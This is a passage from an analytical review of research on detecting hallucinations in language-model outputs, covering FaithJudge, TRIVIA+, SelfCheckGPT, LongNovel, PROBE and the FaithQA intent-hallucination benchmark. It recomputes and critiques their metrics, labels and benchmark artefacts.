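FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues introduced, helps the judge assess a summary by including in its prompt the other nine summaries of the same article, along with the annotators' labels, the words they marked and the related passages in the article. With this prompt, o3-mini-high's balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose from 68.8% to 84.0%. The 84.0% figure can be reconstructed from the published counts.

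| Human label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 | 81.3% |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 | 56.7% |
| Benign | 84 | 34 | 40.5% |
| Consistent | 203 | 27 | 13.3% |

FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (81.3%) and missed the other 74. It passed 176 of the 203 consistent summaries (86.7%). The average of the two percentages is 84.0%.

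The examples may help both by showing the judge how strict the annotators were and by revealing errors that other models made with the same article. If two models misread a sentence in the same way, the judge can recognise the second error from the first, much as the judges in MonperrusBench could use their list of known errors. Tamber and colleagues found that adding examples made the judge catch more errors and raise slightly more false alarms, but this would happen under either explanation. Testing the judge with annotated summaries of other articles would help to separate the two.

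The nine examples did not help every judge. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.8% with them and 60.9% with the FACTS prompt alone, so it may have been too weak to use them. GPT-4o reached 79.5%. Combining judges by majority vote gave at most 80.7%, less than o3-mini-high scored on its own.

The method needs human annotations for every article. This is practical for a leaderboard, where each new model summarises the same articles and the annotations can be reused, but the method can't help a company check a summary of a contract nobody has annotated. The 84.0% therefore measures how well FaithJudge extends existing human annotations to new summaries, and 68.8% is closer to what the same judge could achieve on a new, similarly difficult article.

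The extra help did improve the ranking of models. Among the 45 possible pairs of ten models, FaithJudge ordered six differently from the human annotators, while Vectara's leaderboard, which used HHEM, ordered 16 differently. Much of the work on FaithBench and FaithJudge took place at Vectara, which sells a commercial version of HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations. Both papers report HHEM's weak results openly, but a company that sells detection has an interest in showing that the problem remains serious.

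### What the 84% leaves out

The headline figure excludes the 151 benign and questionable summaries, a fifth of the total. A working detector has no such option, because it must either flag or pass each one. The result then depends on how one counts them:

- If both kinds count as faulty, FaithJudge catches 394 of 547 faulty summaries and its balanced accuracy is 79.4%.
- If questionable summaries count as faulty and benign ones as sound, the rule in the original FaithBench test, it is 78.2%.
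- If both count as sound, it is 76.7%.

Tamber and colleagues report that the judge scored 77.6% with examples under the first rule, apparently for 72 of the 75 articles. It scored 65.2% without examples under the same rule, so the examples still raised its score by about 12 points.

Giving the judge a separate "benign" option didn't solve the problem. It chose that label for only 10 of the 84 benign summaries, and labeled 51 as consistent and 23 as unwanted.

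Counting benign content as hallucination also changes which models look reliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third among the ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted, with 48% of its summaries affected. When benign and questionable content counted too, it fell to seventh, with 83% affected. It often added true information, which some readers would welcome and others would consider a breach of the instructions.

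### True, but not in the article

Qi, Cao and colleagues built a test for this kind of content, FHSumBench, in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (2025). They used a program to find names in sound news summaries, then inserted a short description from the database Wikidata after a name. A correct description produced a statement that was true but missing from the article, and a random description of something else produced a false one. In their example, they add "a city of the United Kingdom" or "a city in America" to a summary about a hospital in Belfast.

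The resulting 1,336 summaries fall into three groups of similar size: true additions, false additions and no additions. The judge has to identify which group each summary belongs to, and random guessing gives an F1 of about 0.32, averaged over the three groups. GPT-4o scored 0.46, and asking it to think step by step barely changed this. Its best score, 0.50, came from a method that first looked for evidence in the article and then searched a knowledge base for whatever was missing.

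The main difficulty was additions that were true but not in the article. Qi, Cao and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4o's errors and found that in 19 it had reported no hallucination, because it relied on background knowledge or treated the added words as if they came from the article. In nine others, it called the addition false for lack of evidence. The two-stage search corrected 11 of the 19. Knowledge that helps a model judge whether a statement is true can get in the way here, since a model that has learned where Belfast is can easily fail to check whether the article mentions it. Larger size did not remove the problem, as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did no better than the 32-billion one.

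These additions are artificial. Nearly all have the same grammatical form, and a random description may look absurd beside the name. Real models blend outside knowledge into a summary more smoothly. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus collecting his sixth green jacket. The summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would call this a paraphrase, but other readers would need to look up what the jacket means.

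Ding and colleagues therefore created a separate category for sentences that are true but depend on outside knowledge, and required annotators to cite a reliable web page for each. They reused FaithBench articles, discarded the old labels and added summaries by newer models, including GPT-5. Of the 2,044 sentences, about 9% fell into the new category and about 15% were unfaithful. The judges mostly labelled the sentences in the new category as faithful.

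The relabelling also exposed mistakes in FaithBench. One summary has the golfer Camilo Villegas "tying the record" with two holes-in-one, but the record in the article was for five holes-in-one by all players combined on a single day. Of four FaithBench annotators, one had called the sentence benign and two had called it questionable. Such errors could inflate FaithJudge's score, because FaithJudge is given the annotations as examples and is also scored against them.

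### Newer judges and the current leaderboard

No one appears to have published a rerun of FaithBench with a 2026 judge. In the closest test, by Ding and colleagues, GPT-5, a 2025 model, checked individual sentences without being given annotated examples. It caught 71.0% of the unfaithful sentences, and its balanced accuracy of 82.5% implies a false alarm rate of about 6%. MiniCheck 7B caught only 25.7%. These figures again exclude sentences that depend on outside knowledge.

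Disagreements with five models, including GPT-5, led the annotators to review their labels, which may have moved the final labels closer to GPT-5's verdicts. GPT-5's balanced accuracy rose to 83.6% when it could also search for outside evidence. But it searched only web pages that the annotators had already collected, whereas a judge using the open web would have to find the right page first.

Small trained detectors have improved as well. Si and colleagues trained FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter model, to explain its verdicts, and rewarded it when its explanation helped a weaker model reach the right answer. Its average macro-F1 on 12 tasks was 86.4%, compared with 86.1% for GPT-5.2, and checking 1,200 examples cost about $0.10 instead of $15.30. The comparison used a version of the data from which earlier researchers had removed ambiguous and mislabelled examples, so it leaves out much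 of what makes FaithBench hard.

Vectara has since replaced the roughly 1,000 articles on its leaderboard with more than 7,700, some of them much longer. The judge is now a commercial version of HHEM. Vectara instructs each model to use only the information in the passage, so even a true addition violates the instructions. In the first results, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a hallucination rate of 3.3%, while the more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. In a May 2026 snapshot that CodingFleet (2026) reproduced, the rates were 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

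These rates include HHEM's own mistakes. With this many articles, chance alone is unlikely to explain the 2.2-point difference between the two Claude models. But the difference could arise because HHEM wrongly flags sound summaries from one model more often than from the other. Checking this would require human labels for both models' summaries.

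## Long documents and unreliable labels

A person can check an answer against a few paragraphs in a minute or two. Checking it against a document of 90,000 characters takes far longer, and the person can easily miss the one sentence that matters. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a test set built to find out how well detectors work on longer texts. It contains 3,224 answers to questions about a supplied text. These texts average 9,300 characters, about seven times the average in RAGTruth's question-answering part, and the longest has 94,000. In TRIVIA+, a hallucination is anything in an answer that the supplied text contradicts or does not support, even if it is true.

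### Up to six votes on a sentence

The questions and texts come from five existing datasets that cover trivia, web searches, Covid-19 and reasoning about a paragraph. Three models answered the questions: Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a large commercial model from 2024 that the researchers could not name for legal reasons.

Eighteen annotators labelled each sentence of the answers as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (a remark such as "this is based on the article"). An answer counts as faulty if even one sentence is contradicted or not mentioned. In the published example, a model writes that the Battle of Gettysburg "resulted in over 50,000 casualties". The supplied text describes the battle as the war's worst for casualties but gives no number, so the answer is faulty.

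After two rounds of training, single annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. If the annotators' mistakes had been independent, agreeing pairs would have been right at least 92% of the time, so annotators probably tended to get the same sentences wrong.

Chen and colleagues therefore had two people label each sample in the first third of the data, adding two more if the first two disagreed and another two if there was still no clear majority. They then removed the weakest annotators and had three people label each remaining sample. Agreement among three annotators was still only 0.46 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people.

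### Candidates chosen by low word overlap

To give the annotators more errors to find, Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the commercial model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the reference answer. The annotators still found only 18.4% of that model's answers faulty, compared with 41.2% for Gemma and 42.6% for Mixtral. As in the tests on short questions, low overlap with the reference answer was a poor sign of error.

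The filter could also make the test unrepresentative, because it removes wrong answers that share most of their words with the right one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but conclude from their own check that the filter doesn't favour errors that are easy to detect. They compared answers scoring below 0.01 on ROUGE with those scoring between 0.01 and 0.1. The fine-tuned model's AUROC was 0.775 in the lower band and 0.723 in the higher one. For the two versions of SelfCheckGPT, described below, AUROC differed between the bands by at most 0.02.

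This check is inconclusive because both bands lie below the cut-off, and the concern is about answers above it. The fine-tuned model's results suggest that errors may get harder to detect as overlap rises. The check also doesn't cover the judges.

### Asking again and comparing the answers

One of the detectors in the test, SelfCheckGPT, needs neither a source text nor a reference answer. Manakul and colleagues reasoned that a model which knows a fact will state it consistently, while invented details will change from one attempt to the next. The version that Chen and colleagues used works as follows:

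1. A model answers the same question several more times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. An entailment model compares each sentence of the original answer with each new answer. It produces a raw score for entailment, *z*ₑ, and one for contradiction, *z*꜀, and the detector turns these into a probability of contradiction, exp(*z*꜀) ÷ (exp(*z*ₑ) + exp(*z*꜀)).
3. The sentence's score is the average of these probabilities over all the new answers.

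If three new answers contradict a date with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the date scores 0.6, the average. The method misses mistakes that the model makes every time, because they score low.

The formula also omits the neutral outcome, in which a new answer neither supports nor contradicts the sentence. Suppose the entailment model gives neutral a probability of 0.96, contradiction 0.03 and entailment 0.01. The detector then computes 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.01), or 0.75, although the new answer simply doesn't mention the detail. Long answers contain many details that another answer could leave out, which may cause false alarms.

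Manakul and colleagues drew 20 new answers from GPT-3, the model that had written the originals. Chen and colleagues drew three, apparently from Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4-mini instead of the model that wrote the answer. Their version therefore measures whether a second model would answer the same way, so it is not really a self-check.

### A plain judge holds its own

The other detectors were a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge from 2024, the same judge with two variants of its prompt, and Mistral 7B fine-tuned on labelled answers. The judge was given the text, the question and the answer. One variant added three examples that the judge had previously got wrong, and the other ran this longer prompt through an automatic prompt improver. The table covers the 645 test answers, of which 224 were faulty. The false alarm rates were calculated from the published figures.

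| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude judge | 0.601 | 0.821 | 0.694 | 0.29 | 0.766 |
| Claude judge, three examples | 0.585 | 0.848 | 0.692 | 0.32 | 0.764 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.629 | 0.728 | 0.675 | 0.23 | 0.795 |
| Claude judge, optimised prompt | 0.564 | 0.826 | 0.670 | 0.34 | 0.743 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.581 | 0.772 | 0.663 | 0.30 | 0.777 |
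| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.486 | 0.835 | 0.614 | 0.47 | 0.729 |

The plain judge had the highest F1, but it missed 40 of the 224 faulty answers and flagged 122 of the 421 sound ones. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.52. The top five detectors have F1 scores within about 0.03 of each other, a difference that could be due to chance in a test of this size.

SelfCheckGPT with Claude leads on AUROC, where graded scores have an advantage over the judge's yes-or-no verdicts. The judge had no threshold to tune, but Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model on the test data, which makes those two methods' F1 scores look better than they would in use.

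SelfCheckGPT was worse at detecting content absent from the text than at detecting contradictions. With GPT-4-mini, it caught 86.8% of the answers containing a contradiction but 59.3% of those whose only problem was absent content. This makes sense because the method looks for contradictions, although the 59.3% figure is probably based on just 27 answers.

### How a trained classifier reached 0.996

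Chen and colleagues ran the same detectors on HaluEval, which contains false answers that ChatGPT was asked to write, and on RAGTruth, which contains errors that occurred naturally. They fine-tuned Mistral separately on each dataset's training examples.

| Detector | HaluEval: F1 | AUROC | RAGTruth: F1 | AUROC | TRIVIA+: F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.671 | 0.871 | 0.663 | 0.777 |
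| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.869 | 0.906 | 0.346 | 0.586 | 0.675 | 0.795 |
| Claude judge | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.617 | 0.825 | 0.694 | 0.766 |

Every detector had a lower F1 on natural errors than on requested ones. On RAGTruth, this is at least partly because about 18% of the test answers are faulty, compared with half of HaluEval's, and F1 tends to fall when faulty answers are rarer. Measured by AUROC, the judge did slightly better on RAGTruth than on HaluEval, and only the fine-tuned model and SelfCheckGPT did clearly better on the requested errors than on both sets of natural ones.

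A simple explanation for the fine-tuned model's result is answer length. *Chainpoll* (2023) reports that HaluEval's false answers average 66 characters and its correct ones 14. About 90% of the correct answers have fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones. A program that ignored the passage and flagged every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore catch 95% of the errors, with a false alarm rate of about 10%. Its F1 would be about 0.93, well above the judge's.

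In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues also found that false answers in HaluEval were longer than correct ones, and they take this as a sign of a fundamental link between wordiness and hallucination. HaluEval is poor evidence for this link because ChatGPT produced the false answers by rewriting short reference answers under instructions.

The trained classifier could reach 0.996 on the same dataset where embedding similarity failed because it can learn any feature that separates sound answers from false ones, including length and ChatGPT's style. Sinha's embedding detector measures only how far an answer is from the source. The false answers are on the same topic as the passage, so the detector had to flag every sound answer to catch 95% of the errors.

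Chen and colleagues' plot of the embeddings, which they arranged using labelled training examples, fits this account. HaluEval's false answers formed a separate group, while natural errors in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ were mixed in with sound answers. The embeddings contained information that distinguished HaluEval's false answers, but comparing answers with the source did not use it.

Answer length may even have skewed the embedding score against correct answers. A false answer written as a full sentence can share more vocabulary with the passage than a correct two-word answer does, which can place its embedding closer to the passage's. This could help explain why Sinha's detector did worse than chance at a recall of 67%, but testing it would require answers of equal length.

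Errors inserted on request can also exaggerate the benefits of training. *LongNovel* (2026) tests detectors on summaries of novels, some written by models in the ordinary way and others into which models inserted errors on request. Training Qwen3 8B on the ordinary summaries alone raised its balanced accuracy on texts of about 16,000 tokens only from 0.568 to 0.577. Adding the summaries with inserted errors raised it to 0.773. The researchers credit the quality of those examples, but the test set contains errors made by the same method, so the model may partly have learned to recognise the method.

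### What a longer text does to the scores

Chen and colleagues divided the TRIVIA+ results by the length of the supplied text. All six detectors had lower F1 scores on texts of more than 5,000 characters, which is only about two pages. The judge's score fell from 0.712 on texts under 1,000 characters to 0.621, and most of the other detectors' scores fell further.

Part of this drop occurs because fewer of the answers for long texts are faulty, not because long texts are harder to read. Annotators found faults in 40.0% of the answers for short texts and 27.8% for long ones. The last column of the table shows the estimated fall in F1 from this difference alone, if each detector kept the same recall and false alarm rate at every length.

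| Detector | Under 1,000 | 1,000–5,000 | Over 5,000 | Fall, short to long | Fall expected from error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Claude judge, three examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Claude judge, optimised prompt | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.535 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.506 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
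| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The lower error rate could explain the plain judge's entire drop. The fine-tuned model and both versions of SelfCheckGPT dropped much further than expected, so they probably did get worse. The estimate is rough because the error rates are for the whole dataset and the test set has only about 55 faulty answers to long texts.

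The fine-tuned model was at a disadvantage on long texts because Chen and colleagues had removed the longest 16% of its training examples. Another detector, ReDeEP, uses the attention patterns of a Llama 2 model to estimate how much an answer relies on the supplied text. The memory this needs grows with the square of the text's length. On a graphics processor with 95 gigabytes of memory, ReDeEP couldn't process between 14% and 22% of the test answers, depending on the size of the Llama model.

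No one appears to have published a rerun of TRIVIA+ with a 2026 judge, but LongNovel tests newer models on much longer texts. Its shortest novel excerpts, at about 16,000 tokens, are nearly as long as the longest texts in TRIVIA+. Half of the summaries are faulty at every length, so changes in that share cannot affect the comparison across lengths. The figures are balanced accuracy.

| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
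|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash (2026) | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.2-chat (2025) | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3 32B (2025) | 0.590 | 0.575 | 0.597 | 0.580 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 0.525 | 0.077 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The researchers describe a general decline with length, but DeepSeek-v4-flash shows none. Each of the two longest settings has only 100 summaries, so the 95% confidence intervals at 100,000 tokens are wide: 0.75 to 0.90 for DeepSeek-v4-flash and 0.58 to 0.76 for Claude. Llama's scores are zeros because it never gave a usable verdict. It repeated itself or wrote a new summary of the novel, and the researchers counted these replies as wrong.

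The models' mistakes on long texts included many false alarms. They flagged summaries for using different words from the novel or leaving out minor details, and they often flagged general statements that fairly described a series of actions.

LongNovel's labels are less reliable than TRIVIA+'s. Models supplied the first labels and wrote many of the errors. Two annotators checked only 204 of the 600 test summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the models that wrote the errors.

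### When a model supplies the labels

Chen and colleagues also measured how much a language model's labels distort the results by scoring their detectors on both human labels and labels from a commercial model.

| Detector | F1, human labels | F1, model's labels | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude judge, three examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.738 | 0.930 |
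| Claude judge, optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.718 | 0.913 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.757 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.727 | 0.685 |

The model's labels seem to be the plain Claude judge's own verdicts. Both come from the same prompt and match the human labels 74.9% of the time, and the paper gives no score for the plain judge on the model's labels. The judge with three examples scores 0.929 on these labels, which therefore mostly measures how often the model gives the same verdict when the prompt changes slightly.

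SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model also had higher F1 against the judge's labels than against the human ones, but for a different reason. Their accuracy was lower, meaning they agreed with the judge less often than with people. Their F1 rose because the judge marked about 47% of the answers as faulty, whereas people marked only 35%.

Human labeling errors lowered the judge's score less than random ones did. When Chen and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels at random, the plain judge's F1 fell from 0.694 to 0.609. When they replaced 15% with the labels of annotators who had disagreed with the majority, it fell only to 0.680 or 0.651, depending on how they chose the replacements. Annotators mostly disagree about difficult answers, and the judge was already getting many of those wrong. A judge's score can therefore look acceptable even if many of the test labels are wrong.

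Model-generated labels did less harm when used for training. The fine-tuned model's F1 was 0.663 after training on human labels and 0.643 after training on model-generated ones, about a quarter of which were wrong. Random labelling mistakes did as much damage in this training test, with an F1 of 0.631, although the paper's introduction claims that realistic mistakes, unlike random ones, significantly hinder detection.

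Established human labels can also be badly incomplete. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a re-annotation of 408 RAGTruth answers that raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. They relabelled 2,675 answers themselves and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original annotators had. When a detector finds an error that the annotators missed, it is counted as a false alarm, so incomplete labels probably explain some of the poor precision that judges showed on RAGTruth. The new labels are also open to doubt, because two of the paper's authors made them and then used them to test their own detector.

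### Finding the right sentence

A single verdict on an answer doesn't reveal where a judge went wrong. Zhang, Belcak and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, therefore split detection into four steps and tested models on each one separately, with 12,000 cases from summarisation, question answering and style transfer. The Gettysburg answer shows what the steps involve:

1. Claim decomposition: The judge splits the sentence into two claims, that the battle took place near Gettysburg and that it caused over 50,000 casualties.
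2. Evidence finding: It looks for the parts of the text that bear on each claim, here the sentence about the location and the one about casualties.
3. Evidence evaluation: It decides that the text supports the location but not the number.
4. Hallucination localisation: It marks "over 50,000" as the faulty words.

The models were weakest at finding evidence, and all of them did considerably better when they worked through separate steps than when they gave a single verdict. Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on their training data substantially improved evidence finding, so the weakness is at least partly due to a lack of training on the task.

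Poor evidence finding should especially cause false alarms. If a judge overlooks the sentence that supports a claim, it will wrongly flag the claim as unsupported. A careful judge that overlooks a sentence contradicting a false claim would still flag the claim, because it would find no support for it. However, a judge that relies on its own knowledge when it finds no evidence may miss the error.

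One remedy is to search the text in small pieces. Yu and colleagues' detector checks each claim against short overlapping groups of sentences, then against the whole text. In their example, a model writes that verified new users can extend a free trial once, by seven days. One sentence of the policy limits the extension to the free trial, the next limits it to verified new users, and a later one gives the seven days. No short group contains all three, so the first check wrongly marks the claim as unsupported, and the second corrects the mistake. In their tests, checking each claim against small pieces produced most of the improvement, and the second check helped only on some data.

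*Fast and Faithful* (2026) instead trains a detector to read the entire document at once, because cutting a document short can silently remove the evidence the detector needs.

Searching in pieces can also cause extra false alarms, just as splitting a summary into claims can. LongNovel divided each summary into short segments, matched each segment to a part of the novel, and accepted the summary only if every segment passed. At 100,000 tokens, GPT-5.2-chat's score barely changed, from 0.740 to 0.750, but DeepSeek-v3's fell from 0.670 to 0.500. LongNovel attributes the difference to DeepSeek-v3's higher error rate on each segment.

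## Answers that are true but miss part of the request

A detector that compares an answer with a document can pass an answer that doesn't do what the user asked. In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) call this fault an intent hallucination. Their term covers user-intent mismatches in general, so "hallucination" has a wider meaning here than in the studies of summaries and long documents. To find such faults, a judge has to work out what the user's request requires.

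### Answering a different request

Hao and colleagues treat a query *q* as a set of constraints *C*(*q*), each a single requirement that the response must meet. They write *Ĉ*(*q*) for the constraints that the model actually responds to. An intent hallucination is the departure from the ideal response that results when the two sets differ. A detector can't observe *Ĉ*(*q*) directly, so it has to infer it from the response.

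In an omission, the model drops one of the constraints. For example, a user asks for three explorers from Spain who sailed around the world, and GPT-4o lists Ferdinand Magellan, adding that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. The answer would suit a request for European explorers. Hao and colleagues call it factually accurate, although Magellan died in the Philippines in 1521, before the voyage was finished. Juan Sebastián Elcano, the Spaniard who brought the last ship home, would have been a correct answer.

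In a misinterpretation, the model responds to something the user never supplied. For example, a user asks for a summary of an article but doesn't include the article, and GPT-4o summarises one it made up when it should have asked for the missing text.

The two are sometimes hard to tell apart. The Magellan answer, for example, could also come from misreading "from Spain" as "sailing for Spain". The annotators who labeled the real chats in AuthenHallu would probably have called both examples input-conflicting.

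### Twenty thousand requests

Hao and colleagues built FaithQA, a benchmark of 20,068 queries. GPT-4 wrote the queries, a language model checked that each one was answerable, and human experts checked them again.

The 5,000 omission queries in FaithQA ask for stories, poems or lists of facts. Easy ones have up to four constraints and hard ones have more. At least one published example is impossible as written, because it asks for a poem with seven words in every line, each word ending in a different vowel, but allows only five vowels. Faulty queries may therefore cause some failures on FaithQA.

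Each of the 15,068 misinterpretation queries needs several texts, and the researchers removed one. In 3,210 of them, the model has to use an article to judge how well a response answers a query, but the article, the response or the query is missing. In the rest, it has to summarise and compare three news articles or explain how they relate, but it receives only two. A good response points out that a text is missing.

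Hao and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 on samples of the queries. The table gives the percentage of fully satisfactory responses, meaning those that the judge, GPT-4o, found to meet every constraint. The figures for lists and stories are averages calculated from the published results.

| Model | Lists | Stories | Poems | Judging a response, one input missing | Relating articles, one missing | Summarising articles, one missing |
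|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49 | 38 | 40 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 | 31 | 30 | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 57 | 29 | 51 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46 | 25 | 27 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37 | 34 | 60 | 29 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 41 | 32 | 47 | 22 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 8 | 7 | 23 | 22 | 11 |

These rates are outdated and of little use for judging current models, and Hao and colleagues included no reasoning models. GPT-4o also judged its own answers, but repeating the evaluation on 500 examples with Claude 3 as the judge gave very similar results for the models (a correlation of 0.93).

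According to the paper, the rate falls consistently as the number of constraints grows. On the lists, it fell in 16 of the 21 model-topic combinations, but Llama 3 70B did better on the hard queries (62%) than on the easy ones (52%). The hard list queries also concern less familiar subjects, which could explain part of the fall. The stories are better evidence because the researchers drew the story constraints from a common pool of 40. The rate on the stories fell for all seven models, including from 53% to 22% for GPT-4o.

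The results for missing inputs are less reliable. Mistral 7B, the weakest model on the omission tasks, has the best rates on two of the three misinterpretation tasks. An appendix breaks down the results by whether the query, the response or the article was missing, a breakdown that fits only the task of judging a response. The appendix figures average 25% for GPT-4o and 2% for Mistral, but the main table lists 9% and 23%. The ranking of the models on this task is in doubt, although no model averages more than a third in either the appendix or the main table.

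The models usually responded as if nothing were missing. In one example that lacked the query, GPT-4o assessed how well the response summarised the article instead of how well it answered the query. In another, it invented the missing third article. Some responses did tell the user that the invented article was hypothetical.

A small change to the prompt may prevent much of this. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), models answered questions that their reference material only partly covered. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding a one-sentence instruction to stay within the material lowered these rates to 0% and 6%, though Llama then withheld an answer on 7% of the parts the material did cover. The FaithQA rates may likewise reflect models' default behavior more than their ability.

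### How Constraint Score works

Hao and colleagues also propose a detector, Constraint Score, which uses GPT-4o as a judge in four steps:

1. The judge checks whether the request includes all the material it needs. If something is missing, the judge stops and asks for it.
2. It splits the request into constraints and sorts them. Location, time, subject and action are mandatory, qualifiers and quantities are important, and everything else is optional.
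3. It decides, yes or no, whether the response meets each constraint.
4. The score is the weight of the constraints met, divided by the total weight, times ten. A mandatory constraint has a weight of 3, an important one 2 and an optional one 1.

One FaithQA query asks for three European explorers who sailed around the world before the 18th century, excluding anyone born in England or Portugal. Under the rules above, it could have four mandatory constraints (the answer is a list, and its entries are explorers, European and from before the 18th century), two important ones (there are three names, and each person sailed around the world) and one optional one (the exclusion). The total weight is 4 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 17.

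| Constraint missed | Weight met | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 10.0 |
| Not born in England or Portugal (optional) | 16 | 9.4 |
| Sailed around the world (important) | 15 | 8.8 |
| Before the 18th century (mandatory) | 14 | 8.2 |

A list of explorers who never sailed around the world scores 8.8, even though it would be useless to this user. GPT-4o included Magellan in its answer to this query, and his Portuguese birth would lower the score by only 0.6 points, because the paper treats exclusions as optional constraints. Hao and colleagues describe a score of 9 or more as strong adherence, so an answer that breaks the user's explicit condition could still count as good.

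The published averages show the same weakness. When one of three articles was missing, GPT-4o's summaries averaged 7.6, although only 6% were fully satisfactory.

A stricter detector could flag every response that misses any constraint. This would catch the Magellan answer but, like splitting a summary into claims, would raise more false alarms. The paper reports that GPT-4o is 98.2% accurate on single constraints. If its errors were independent and as common on constraints a response meets as on those it misses, it would wrongly flag about 12% of responses that meet all seven of their constraints.

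### The human raters used the same method

To compare Constraint Score with human judgment, Hao and colleagues had five paid students rate 1,000 randomly chosen responses. The mean squared error against these ratings was 0.50 for Constraint Score and 4.72 for a GPT-4o judge that gave one overall score from 1 to 10. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 0.7 and 2.2 points.

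The comparison favours Constraint Score because the students' form also required them to break the query into constraints and check the response against each one. Two assessments that follow the same procedure should give similar scores even if the procedure misses what matters most to the user. If the students also gave 8.8 to the list of explorers who never sailed around the world, Constraint Score would have an error of zero on that response. A better test would compare Constraint Score with ratings that the people who made the requests gave without a form.

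The rival judge's published prompt also includes instructions to list the constraints and check them, but its output format includes no overall score. It's unclear how the researchers obtained one. It's also unclear whether the gap between the two methods comes from breaking up the request or from the fixed arithmetic that follows. Mean squared error doesn't measure how many faulty answers either method would catch.

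Some separate evidence suggests that an output can get a high overall score while missing part of the request. Peng (2026), in *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, described each of 30 tasks in eight parts, such as the purpose and the intended audience, then removed one part at a time from the prompt and collected outputs from six models of 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek-V3, as the judge, gave each output an overall score out of 5 and also scored each part against the full prompt. 58.6% of the English outputs and 25.7% of the Chinese outputs had a perfect overall score even though the separate scores showed that some of the original intent was missing.

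Two people rated 25 of these outputs and gave them an average of 3.1, compared with the judge's 5. But they also gave an average of only 3.9 to the 15 outputs that the judge had rated highly on both measures, so less than half of the 1.9-point gap is specific to outputs with missing intent. The two raters' overall scores hardly agreed beyond chance (kappa 0.006). The judge seems to have given its overall score before it saw the part of the prompt that Peng had removed. If so, a 5 was reasonable for the prompt it had.

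### Why fact-checking misses these answers

A fact-checker looks up the statements in an answer and marks the false ones without considering the request. It passes the statement that Magellan sailed under the Spanish flag because the statement is true, and better knowledge wouldn't change that. It would also pass the made-up summary if that happened to contain only true statements. A detector that tests for support from a source could catch the summary, but only if its designers gave it the user's actual input, which contains no article.

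Hao and colleagues tried to measure how many off-target answers are factually accurate. They used GPT-4o to check the faulty answers to the list queries, with Wikipedia as a second source. They define the "Factual Verifiable Hallucination Rate" as the percentage of hallucinated responses that proved factually accurate. If the rate matches that definition, a perfect fact-checker would miss that percentage of hallucinated responses.

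The paper's interpretation contradicts this definition. The rate is lower for GPT-4o than for GPT-4o-mini, and lower for Llama 3 70B than for Llama 3 8B. By the definition, the larger models' off-target answers contained factual errors more often, so fact-checking should catch more of them, but Hao and colleagues conclude that it catches fewer. Their conclusion would follow if the rate were the percentage of off-target answers that a fact-check exposes, as its name suggests. The table shows both readings, as simple averages over three topics and two levels of difficulty.

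| Model | Missed by a perfect fact-checker, by the definition | Missed, by the paper's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 26% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40% | 60% |
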